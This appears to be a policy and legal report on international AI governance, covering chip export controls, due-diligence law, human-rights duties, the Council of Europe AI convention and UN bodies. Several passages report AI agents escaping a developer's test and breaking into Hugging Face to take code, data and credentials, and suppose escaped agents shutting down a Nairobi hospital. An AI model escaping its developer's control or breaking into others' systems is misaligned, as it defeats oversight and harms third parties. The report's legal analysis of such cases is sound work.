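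Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting computers in other countries, which American rules generally allowed in April 2026. In November the United States moved to limit such access in several countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, still complained about reports that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

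These problems come from the limits of jurisdiction to enforce. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, and selling the controlled chips is legal inside China. Even a country that can write rules for the whole chip industry needs other governments to help enforce them.

The controls still have an effect. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, argues that the worldwide shortage of AI chips gives the United States more leverage over where the chips go.

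But export controls limit a developer's computing power without requiring it to work carefully. A Chinese company with fewer chips may build a weaker model, but the controls don't require it to test that model, and they place no new duties on American developers. China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, yet its models have trailed by only seven months on average. Nobody knows how long the lag would be without the controls. Any extra time the controls provide reduces the risk only if American companies use it to make their own models safer.

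### Agreements among a few states

The United States has had some help from its allies. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines, restricted exports of those machines under their own laws. They did this without a new treaty and without waiting for countries that have no such industry.

The Carnegie Endowment expects much of AI governance to develop piecemeal. It calls the likely result a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes and no single body in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with two major treaty systems, a scientific panel, several funds, the G20 group of large economies and a network of cities.

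A regime complex lets states divide the work. A scientific panel can include everyone, while a small group of technically capable states works on testing dangerous models. Companies can join where governments need their expertise. If talks on military AI fail, work on other issues can continue. States can also begin with non-binding principles, which matters because the Carnegie Endowment thinks treaties on many AI issues will be impossible in the short and medium term. It expects some commitments to become binding later, so a treaty could become one part of the complex.

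The same looseness can leave several bodies doing one job while nobody does another, and can make it hard to hold any government responsible. States that dislike one body can turn to a friendlier one or start their own. The Carnegie Endowment itself treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there.

A small group can also have aims that are unsuited to controlling risk. At the second summit of the US-led Pax Silica group in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a declaration that urged governments to approach AI mainly as an opportunity (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, about twenty states, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). The United States did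 not join them. This second group has few developers to oversee. Canada, for example, accounted for just one of the notable models of 2025.

A group's decisions may harm states outside it. For example, a club whose members have a tenth of the world's population might consider an AI project that would bring them a gain of 2 and cause an expected loss of 10, spread evenly over everyone in the world. The members' share of the loss would be 1, so they would approve the project, although it would leave the world 8 worse off. A small club can therefore make the same mistake as a single state that counts only harm at home.

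Supporters of small groups can argue that a body with 193 members might never agree on anything, and that poor countries gain nothing from a seat in a deadlocked negotiation. This argument is fair for urgent technical work, such as warning each other about a new kind of cyberattack, but much weaker when the group decides how much risk everyone should accept. Members could consult outsiders and publish their risk assessments, but countries outside the group would still have no power to refuse the risk.

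Whether a small group is enough also depends on who is in it. Agreements among American allies leave out China, the second-largest host. A group of just the United States and China would include most of the developers, and few other states could undermine it soon. If the two governments made their agreement binding, it would be a treaty, so the alternative to a global treaty may be a smaller treaty.

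### Objections to global rules

Some critics would oppose global rules even if states could agree on them. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, considers a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He argues that no major power will promise to stop developing AI while its adversaries continue, openly or in secret. He also warns that measures against one extreme risk can create others, including war.

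The first point is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a treaty would require each power to hold back only if the others did. Thierer accepts that treaties have helped with nuclear and chemical weapons and could help against some malicious uses of AI. Secret development is a problem of verification, and a government that can't check whether its rivals are complying has good reason to refuse a treaty. The danger of war is greatest if states intend to use military force to uphold a ban, which wouldn't be needed for a duty to test models and report accidents.

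**Sovereignty.** The US government's objection is mainly that other countries should not control American AI. It has made this argument repeatedly in 2026:

- In September it asked the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, points out that this would prevent new bodies from writing rules at all, whatever the rules were.
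- On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle its growth (Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).
- On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed very careful management, but again opposed regulation.

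Reports of the November speech differ on one important word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says Trump opposed any "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which uses reports from the White House press pool, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The first wording would leave room for strict American laws, which the second would seem to exclude.

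A treaty reduces a government's freedom to decide for itself, but the United States would have to consent to it first and could negotiate an exit clause. Staying out of the treaty wouldn't protect Americans from an AI system that escapes in China. The United States also already accepts that one country's security can justify limits on business in another, since its chip controls restrict what companies in Taiwan and Malaysia may sell.

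Some current proposals would take away very little sovereignty. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that, on the day of Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework for managing them. Sharing that information would not let the UN decide which models an American company may build, though a framework might go further, depending on what states put in it.

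In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Yale Journal of International Affairs), Nabil argues against a single global agency for AI, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different expertise and rules, and because experts disagree much more about AI's long-term dangers than about nuclear proliferation. He notes that even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, and eight abstentions, including China's. He would have existing UN bodies work on specific problems and develop voluntary frameworks.

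This is a convincing case against a broad agency with a vague mandate, but a treaty could cover one narrow subject, such as protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft. It could also set a minimum and leave states free to do more. California and New York, for example, have chosen different deadlines for reporting critical incidents, so regulators can compare the results. A treaty that set only the longest deadline allowed would still make such comparisons possible.

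National experiments are most useful when a failure harms only the country that tried the rule. If a state tests a new exam for driving instructors and the exam is bad, its own drivers suffer. But if it relaxes its rule on publishing the weights of dangerous AI models, people everywhere may suffer, and the state can't undo the publication by repealing the rule. The case for letting states set their own rules is therefore much stronger for most uses of AI than for the few acts that nobody can reverse.

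Keeping a treaty up to date is a harder problem, because every amendment may need new consent. Negotiators can put general duties in the treaty and let a technical body revise the thresholds, but this gives that body some of the power governments were reluctant to give up.

One worry is that China would use international bodies to write rules in its own favour. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign by Beijing, which a Chinese vice minister took to a UN meeting that May. China isn't opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). In November, President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026).

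The concern is reasonable, because rival states already compete hard over who leads technical bodies. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work includes internet regulation. But if the United States stays away, China will have more influence over the text, which other governments and foreign customers may later treat as the normal standard. The United States could take part, block bad provisions and still refuse to ratify the result.

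Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes international law for putting most duties on states when a few companies hold much of the power. Some of these companies have more resources than the countries where they operate. Governments in poorer countries often lack the staff to regulate them, so a treaty that gave every state the same duty might achieve very little.

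The development of advanced AI is easier to regulate because it is concentrated in a few countries. A treaty could put the main duties on the states that host developers, and the United States and China have far more capacity to inspect a laboratory than most governments do. Such a treaty wouldn't help much with harm from the way local companies and ministries use AI. Countries would still need their own regulators for that, and many would need money and training to build them.

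### What the alternatives leave uncovered

National and regional laws can deal with most everyday uses of AI. A government can regulate hiring software, medical chatbots or AI in schools where people use them, even if the developer is abroad. Where states mainly need a common test or a quick warning about a new attack, a small group of states or a voluntary standard should be enough, because nobody gains much by cheating.

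Chip controls and host-state laws also help with the largest dangers, but they only partly address two of them. One is that a developer whose government has chosen not to regulate it loses control of an AI system. Other countries can deny that developer chips and customers, but they cannot inspect its tests. The other is the publication of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If even one host state allows publication, the weights can spread, and neither the EU's market power nor an American export licence can bring them back.

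For these cases, any arrangement that could work would have to include both the United States and China. It could start with only those two, but almost four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere, and they would bear much of the harm if the two governments set the limits badly.

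## What does existing international law already require of states?

No treaty requires the United States or China to make AI developers take care. They may still have such a duty under customary international law. Since the 1940s, judges and arbitrators have held that a state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Most of these cases were about pollution, and none was about AI. Just Security describes international law as technology-neutral, meaning that general rules written for older inventions also apply to new ones. But governments disagree about how broadly this rule applies.

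### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitrators, who held in the 1941 *Trail Smelter* award that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Lawyers call this principle the no-harm rule. Canada paid compensation, and the arbitrators limited the smelter's emissions.

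The *Corfu Channel* case arose after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The judges said that a state must not "knowingly" allow anyone to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

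In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI because it covers any such act, whatever the technology. Its weakness is that it applies only if the state knew about the act. The judges did not presume that Albania knew about everything in its waters, but they let Britain prove knowledge by inference, since Albania controlled most of the evidence.

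In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess beforehand the impact of any industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina through their joint river commission before authorising the mills, but did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution. The only mill that had been built kept running, and Argentina received no compensation.

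Some governments later argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, such as fumes from a smelter, and therefore not climate change. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its climate opinion of July 2025. It held that the duty also applies when many states and companies cause the damage together, even if each state's share is hard to determine. Harm from AI could also have several sources. A company in country A might publish a model, another in country B might remove its safeguards, and a criminal might then use it against country C. If the duty covers AI at all, neither A nor B could escape it just by blaming the other.

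### What due diligence demands

A state does not break the duty just because harm occurs. It breaks the duty if it fails to take the measures within its power, so a careful state is not responsible for an accident that happens anyway. According to the International Court of Justice, a diligent state has to:

- pass legislation, set up administrative procedures and enforce them against both public bodies and private companies;
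- actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk;
- assess the risks of dangerous activities before they begin;
- notify and consult other states where this is necessary to prevent the harm;
- take precautions when there are plausible signs of danger, even if the evidence is incomplete.

A state must take more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and states with more money and experts must do more than poorer ones. A government that lacks the means to understand a danger may not be at fault for missing it. The United States and China could hardly use that excuse for AI, because they have many specialists who could examine the models.

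If these standards apply to AI, a host state would have trouble defending itself if it had no law on advanced AI, employed nobody who could test a model and ignored warnings from its own developers. But it would have wide discretion over how to comply. The court let each state decide in its own law what an environmental assessment must contain, and a state could similarly choose between licences, audits and compulsory tests for AI.

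Luo (2026) proposes that states could carry out the duty partly through the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access in defined cases. States would have to require these measures, to the extent that they have a duty themselves; Luo does not argue that international law binds the companies directly. This could be useful where a developer in one country rents servers in another, because the country with the servers could also take reasonable steps.

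### Does the duty cover software?

The most detailed statement of the duty to prevent harm is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. They apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state. The state of origin must require prior authorisation for such activities, assess the risk and notify the states that may be harmed. The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe the danger from advanced AI.

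However, the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the damage that one country's monetary or economic policy can do to another. It explained in its commentary that the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity. In its example of stockpiled weapons, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone fires the weapons in a war.

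AI fits this test badly. A criminal who uses a model to design a pathogen resembles the army that fires the weapons, because a separate human decision comes between the model and the harm. An agent that escapes during testing and opens the gates of a dam is more like the accidental explosion. The flood is physical, but only a series of commands crossed the border to cause it. The Commission's commentary suggests a narrower reading, in which the activity itself must have a physical quality that makes it dangerous, though one could argue that only the final damage has to be physical. An agent that only stole money or data would almost certainly fall outside the articles.

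Despite this limit, a state harmed by foreign AI could still rely on the older and broader principle from *Corfu Channel*, because the articles never became a treaty and the judges in that case did not require physical consequences of this kind. But the state would lose the Commission's list of specific duties, such as prior authorisation, which would help most with AI.

Governments have long disagreed about whether the broader principle applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used as a base for unlawful cyber operations, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since said that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace, and the African Union took the same view in 2024. The United States, Britain and Israel have said there is not enough state practice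 to support a binding rule. The American position matters especially because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming may also be exempt from it.

Even those who accept the duty often interpret it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, includes a rule on due diligence. Most of the group thought that a state must act once it knows, or should know, that a particular operation from its territory is seriously harming another state, but that it need not monitor networks or take general preventive measures. On this view, the United States would have to help stop escaped agents that were attacking Kenya, but it would not have had to regulate the test from which they escaped.

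Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues more broadly that states "arguably" must exercise care when they allow developers to build and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that this duty extends to harm suffered by companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. The pollution cases support a duty to regulate in advance, and the general principle in *Corfu Channel* covers more than pollution. But no international court has yet combined the two in a case about software, so the qualifier "arguably" is warranted.

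### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take a different route to a duty to regulate AI. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they ask whether states must already act against the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts think AI could cause extinction. There is no agreement on how likely this is, but nobody can rule it out.
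2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action when the damage could be serious or irreversible. This is a general principle of international law and is not limited to the environment.
3. The principle obliges states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to life, including threats from private companies, and the precautionary principle applies to threats that are grave but uncertain.
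5. States therefore have a duty to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues leave open what the regulation should contain.

The evidence cited for this risk includes a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinions cannot establish a probability, but the argument requires only a plausible danger. The Hugging Face break-in has since made at least one part of the scenario, agents escaping from their developer's control, much less speculative. But that escape did little damage, which is far from the extinction the argument warns of.

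**Precaution outside environmental law.** States have included precaution in treaties on chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and in the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety. Druzin and colleagues also point out that the Stockholm and Rio declarations on the environment were partly about protecting human life. But their own footnotes contain strong contrary evidence. WTO appeal judges said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that lawyers were still debating whether it was a general principle. Trouwborst, a specialist on the subject, concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

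In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to how careful a state must be when it carries out its duty to prevent environmental harm. It did not announce a free-standing principle for every dangerous technology. Precaution can therefore make an existing duty stricter, but the opinion does not settle whether states have such a duty for AI, which governments dispute.

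Sources differ on whether the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate or only permits them to. The Rio Declaration of 1992 provides that uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". Read literally, this stops states from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't require any particular measure. Crawford reads the principle more weakly, as a justification for states that choose to regulate. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of danger. The opinion is good authority for an obligation, but the judges were interpreting duties that states had already accepted under a treaty.

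The professors also want developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support, and the court refused to do so in *Pulp Mills*. Scientists cannot yet prove that an advanced model is safe, so the rule could amount to a ban on such models.

Critics of precaution object that AI's benefits are concrete while the danger of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a danger, not weighing the danger against every benefit that regulation might delay. They add that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply when the measure is fairly cheap, such as guarding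 a model's files. It helps much less in deciding whether to delay new medicines by a year, because it sets no limit on how much benefit may be given up for safety.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects the right to life. The committee that monitors the treaty says states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly required states to license and supervise dangerous activities by private companies. In some cases about protecting individuals, the court has asked whether there was a "real and immediate risk", but Druzin and colleagues argue that threats to society as a whole call for a broader test.

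The cases support this only in part. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN committee considered threats to life that rising seas might pose in 10 to 15 years, but it found no violation of the right to life because Australia still had time to act. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European court held Turkey responsible after a rubbish tip in Istanbul exploded and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier, and the court found that the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk. Nobody has described in similar detail how and when AI might cause extinction.

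Such cases would be more useful against a narrower danger. Suppose a government institute tests a model, finds that it can help a beginner make a deadly pathogen, and does nothing while the developer publishes the weights. The government would then have known about a specific threat, much as the authorities in Istanbul did. A claim based on the right to life could succeed in that case without any new theory of precaution.

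### Do human rights protect people abroad?

The UN covenant requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice has read this to include people abroad where the state exercises jurisdiction, such as in territory it occupies. In the climate opinion, the Court declined to specify when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. A person in Nairobi whose hospital loses its computers is not under American jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

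Regional courts disagree about whether a state's human rights obligations extend to people abroad who are harmed by activities under its control. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if it controlled the activity that caused the damage. The European Court of Human Rights declined to adopt that approach in 2024, in a climate change case that young people from Portugal brought against 32 other countries. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply outside its territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

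These limits matter less for extinction than for smaller disasters. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill US residents too, so the United States could owe them a duty to prevent it, and everyone else would benefit. It would have no such duty to prevent an attack that harmed only people in Kenya. The human-rights argument therefore applies most broadly to extinction, although that is the hardest danger to prove.

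Druzin and colleagues prefer human-rights law partly because committees and courts already exist to hear complaints. But the United States has not accepted individual complaints under the UN covenant or the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, and neither the covenant's committee nor the court can hear a complaint against China. Complaints would be easier to bring against European governments, but far fewer leading developers are based in their countries.

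### When a company's act counts as the state's

A government harmed by foreign AI might prefer to argue that the host state itself carried out the attack. It would then have to show that the conduct is legally attributable to that state. The acts of ministries, soldiers and police always count as acts of the state. A private company's acts count if the law gave it governmental powers and it was using them, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

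The court applied these ideas after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. It found no proof that the students had acted for the state when they broke in, but it did find that Iran had failed in its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

If an army deploys an AI agent against another country, the deployment is an act of the state even though no soldier chose each step. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state can be responsible before deployment if it fails to ensure that a system it is developing or buying will comply with international law.

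A government does not control a private developer's experiment merely because it licenses the company, taxes it or buys its software. Just Security points out that an AI agent's own action cannot be attributed directly to a state either. In nearly every realistic case, the injured state therefore has to argue that the host state itself failed to regulate or supervise the company.

### If the agents had attacked a hospital in Nairobi

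The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test of these rules because it was mainly an American event and did limited damage. Booth (2026) observes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Suppose that OpenAI's agents had escaped from the same test, broken into a Nairobi hospital's network and shut it down for two days, that ten patients had died, and that Kenya held the United States responsible.

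If no American official had directed the test, Kenya could not claim that the United States had attacked it. It would have to rely on due diligence, and the American government would probably answer that due diligence is not a binding duty in cyberspace. Kenya could cite *Corfu Channel* and point to the ten deaths, which are clearly serious harm. A court might well agree with Kenya, but it would be deciding a question on which governments disagree.

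Next, Kenya would have to show that the United States knew about the danger or should have known. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, but a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its government. Just Security notes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and harm from an agent's unpredictable actions may not be foreseeable. Before July 2026, American lawyers could have argued with some force that nobody expected a test to end this way. That defence would be much weaker in any later case, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such escapes.

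The parties would also disagree about what a careful government would have done. Kenya could say that the United States had more money and expertise than any other country, yet no federal law required OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or assess the danger to people abroad. The United States could point to its laws against hacking, California's law and the lack of any agreed international standard for isolating a test. Kenya's best argument would probably be the missing assessment. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges found that Uruguay had skipped a required procedure, but they did not find that its protection of the river was inadequate.

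If a court accepted only the narrow duty to stop an attack in progress, Kenya could lose altogether. In the real incident, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until days after it had ended. The American government first heard of the attack after it was over, so it could not have breached a duty to stop it.

Kenya would have a serious claim but not a strong one. A second attack of the same kind would make its case considerably stronger, especially if the United States had changed nothing since the first.

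### What Kenya could get, and from whom

A state that breaches its duty must stop the breach if it is continuing, and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again, which here could mean new rules for dangerous tests. The state must also make reparation by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

Compensation is the hardest of these to win. The injured state must show what the International Court of Justice calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. In 2007 the court held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it ordered no compensation because it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. Kenya would have to show that a proper American rule would have kept the agents inside the test. If the agents would have gotten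 out even with OpenAI following the rule, Kenya might get a declaration that the United States was at fault but no compensation.

Kenya would also need a court that could hear its case. It has accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it. Kenya would therefore need American consent or a treaty clause that covered the dispute. Canada agreed to arbitrate over the smelter at Trail, but it was dealing with a powerful neighbour on which it depended. Even a judgment may not bring prompt payment. The court ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949, and Albania did not pay a settlement until 1996.

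Kenya would have some other options:

- It could take countermeasures, such as suspending a duty it owes to the United States under some other agreement. They would have to be proportionate, and they might hurt Kenya more.
- It could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on states' duties regarding AI, as the Assembly did for climate change. This would not require American consent. The opinion would bind nobody and award Kenya nothing, but it could settle whether due diligence covers software.
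- The hospital could sue OpenAI in its home state of California.

The private lawsuit is the most likely source of money, though it is uncertain too. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that American law treats an AI agent very differently. The hospital would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. Hugging Face did not test this in court, as its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action.

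### A duty of care without numbers

Even if every state accepted that due diligence covers AI, the duty would not specify which models to regulate. The EU and California have chosen different computing thresholds, and a court could find both careful enough. It could also accept a government that tested models for dangerous abilities instead of using a computing threshold. This flexibility keeps the duty from going out of date, but it makes a breach hard to prove except in extreme cases, such as a host state with no rules.

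Other countries also have no general right to inspect. Kenya cannot send inspectors to San Francisco or Beijing, and it relies on the host state to decide whether a risk is serious enough to mention. After an accident, the developer would hold most of the evidence. Judges may draw inferences from this, as they did against Albania, but only if both states have agreed to let them hear the case.

States could make the duty more precise without a treaty. According to the International Court of Justice, non-binding standards can help determine how much care the law requires. If most governments endorsed the same method for isolating dangerous tests, a host state that ignored it would find it much harder to argue that it had been diligent. But Just Security warns that governments negotiating an AI treaty might weaken existing legal standards to reach consensus, which would leave countries like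 Kenya with a weaker claim than they have now.

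## What have states agreed on AI so far?

States have concluded one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which is not yet in force. The UN has created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, and governments and companies have endorsed many voluntary principles. The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly on AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

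In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council's 46 member states, among them Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan.

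A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. Under this one, each party has to:

- assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to prevent or reduce them;
- make sure that people whose rights a system significantly affects can get enough information to challenge its decisions, and can complain to an authority;
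- have people told, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human;
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights;
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

Suppose Norway's welfare agency wants to use AI to decide who gets a disability benefit. If the convention bound Norway, the agency would have to check whether the system discriminated against applicants, keep records and let people contest a refusal. Norway could choose how to meet these requirements.

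The negotiators disagreed about how far the convention should cover private companies. Under their compromise, a party must apply all the duties to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the same duties or taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

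The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations on how the convention will be applied to private companies. Norway will apply the main duties to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which applies to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it did not name. The EU's declaration does not mention companies that only develop AI, so it would not cover a Californian developer that trained and tested a model in California without offering it in the EU.

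The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law.

The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception fits accidental escapes better than the one in the EU's AI Act, which refers to planned tests in real-world conditions. If agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital, patients' right to life would be at stake, and the convention could apply. It would be harder to apply it to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents mainly took code, data and login credentials.

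### Why it has no special rule for general-purpose models

The convention requires a party to take stronger measures when an AI system is more likely to harm people's rights or could harm them more severely. This rule applies to both a simple program for sorting job applications and the newest model from OpenAI, because the convention's definition of an AI system covers both. The definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

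This approach works well for discrimination, because a crude system can treat people as unfairly as an advanced one. But it leaves out the features that make advanced models a special concern. The convention sets no threshold for the computing power used to train a model. It does not require developers to find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or to protect the model's weights from theft.

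A government could still use the general duty to manage risk for these purposes. It might decide that a model that helps beginners make pathogens threatens the right to life, and forbid its release. Another government could require only a warning label for the same model, and it would be hard to prove that either had broken the convention. The EU's specific rules for general-purpose models come from its own AI Act, and the convention does not oblige it to keep them in their present form.

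The parties could later add a protocol on advanced models. The convention's preamble expects further agreements on specific issues.

### One ratification out of five

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force at least three months after that. Even if four more states had ratified it at the end of October, it would not have entered into force until February 2027.

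The EU's ratification counts only once, even though the EU has 27 member states. It does not count towards the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so there are enough signatories to meet that requirement if they ratify.

The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. China and Kenya have not signed and currently cannot, because they did not take part in the negotiations. States outside the Council of Europe that did not take part need an invitation, which requires the agreement of all the parties and cannot be issued until the convention enters into force.

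Once in force, the convention will have no court of its own. The parties will meet regularly, read each other's reports and settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful method they choose. Each must also assign at least one domestic body to oversee compliance. Parties may not use the convention to reduce their existing human-rights duties, which partly answers a concern raised in Just Security that an AI treaty could weaken the law that already binds states.

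### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly cannot impose AI rules on states, because its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, but it can create new UN bodies by majority vote. On 26 August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, a resolution setting the terms for two such bodies (Swiss FDFA, *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV*, 2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than government representatives. Their main task is to write a yearly report summarising existing research. The resolution calls for this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can write that models are getting better at hacking, but they are not supposed to tell governments which models to ban.

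The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and others. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, and no government has to accept the summary. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

These bodies may be most useful to governments that cannot test advanced models themselves. A health ministry in a poor country could use the panel's report to judge a developer's claims without hiring its own specialists. But the panel cannot require developers to disclose information, so it may know no more than the ministry about a dangerous test result that a company keeps secret.

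### From consensus to a split vote

The UN General Assembly's first resolutions on AI had very wide support. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was among the 123 co-sponsors. That July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on giving poorer countries fairer access to AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Neither resolution is binding.

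Later decisions were more divided:

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American text on safe AI | No vote needed |
| July 2024 | Chinese text on access to AI | No vote needed |
| August 2025 | Terms for the panel and dialogue | No vote needed |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

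The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against the panel's members. AP (2026) reported that the American government objected strongly but could not prevent the appointments.

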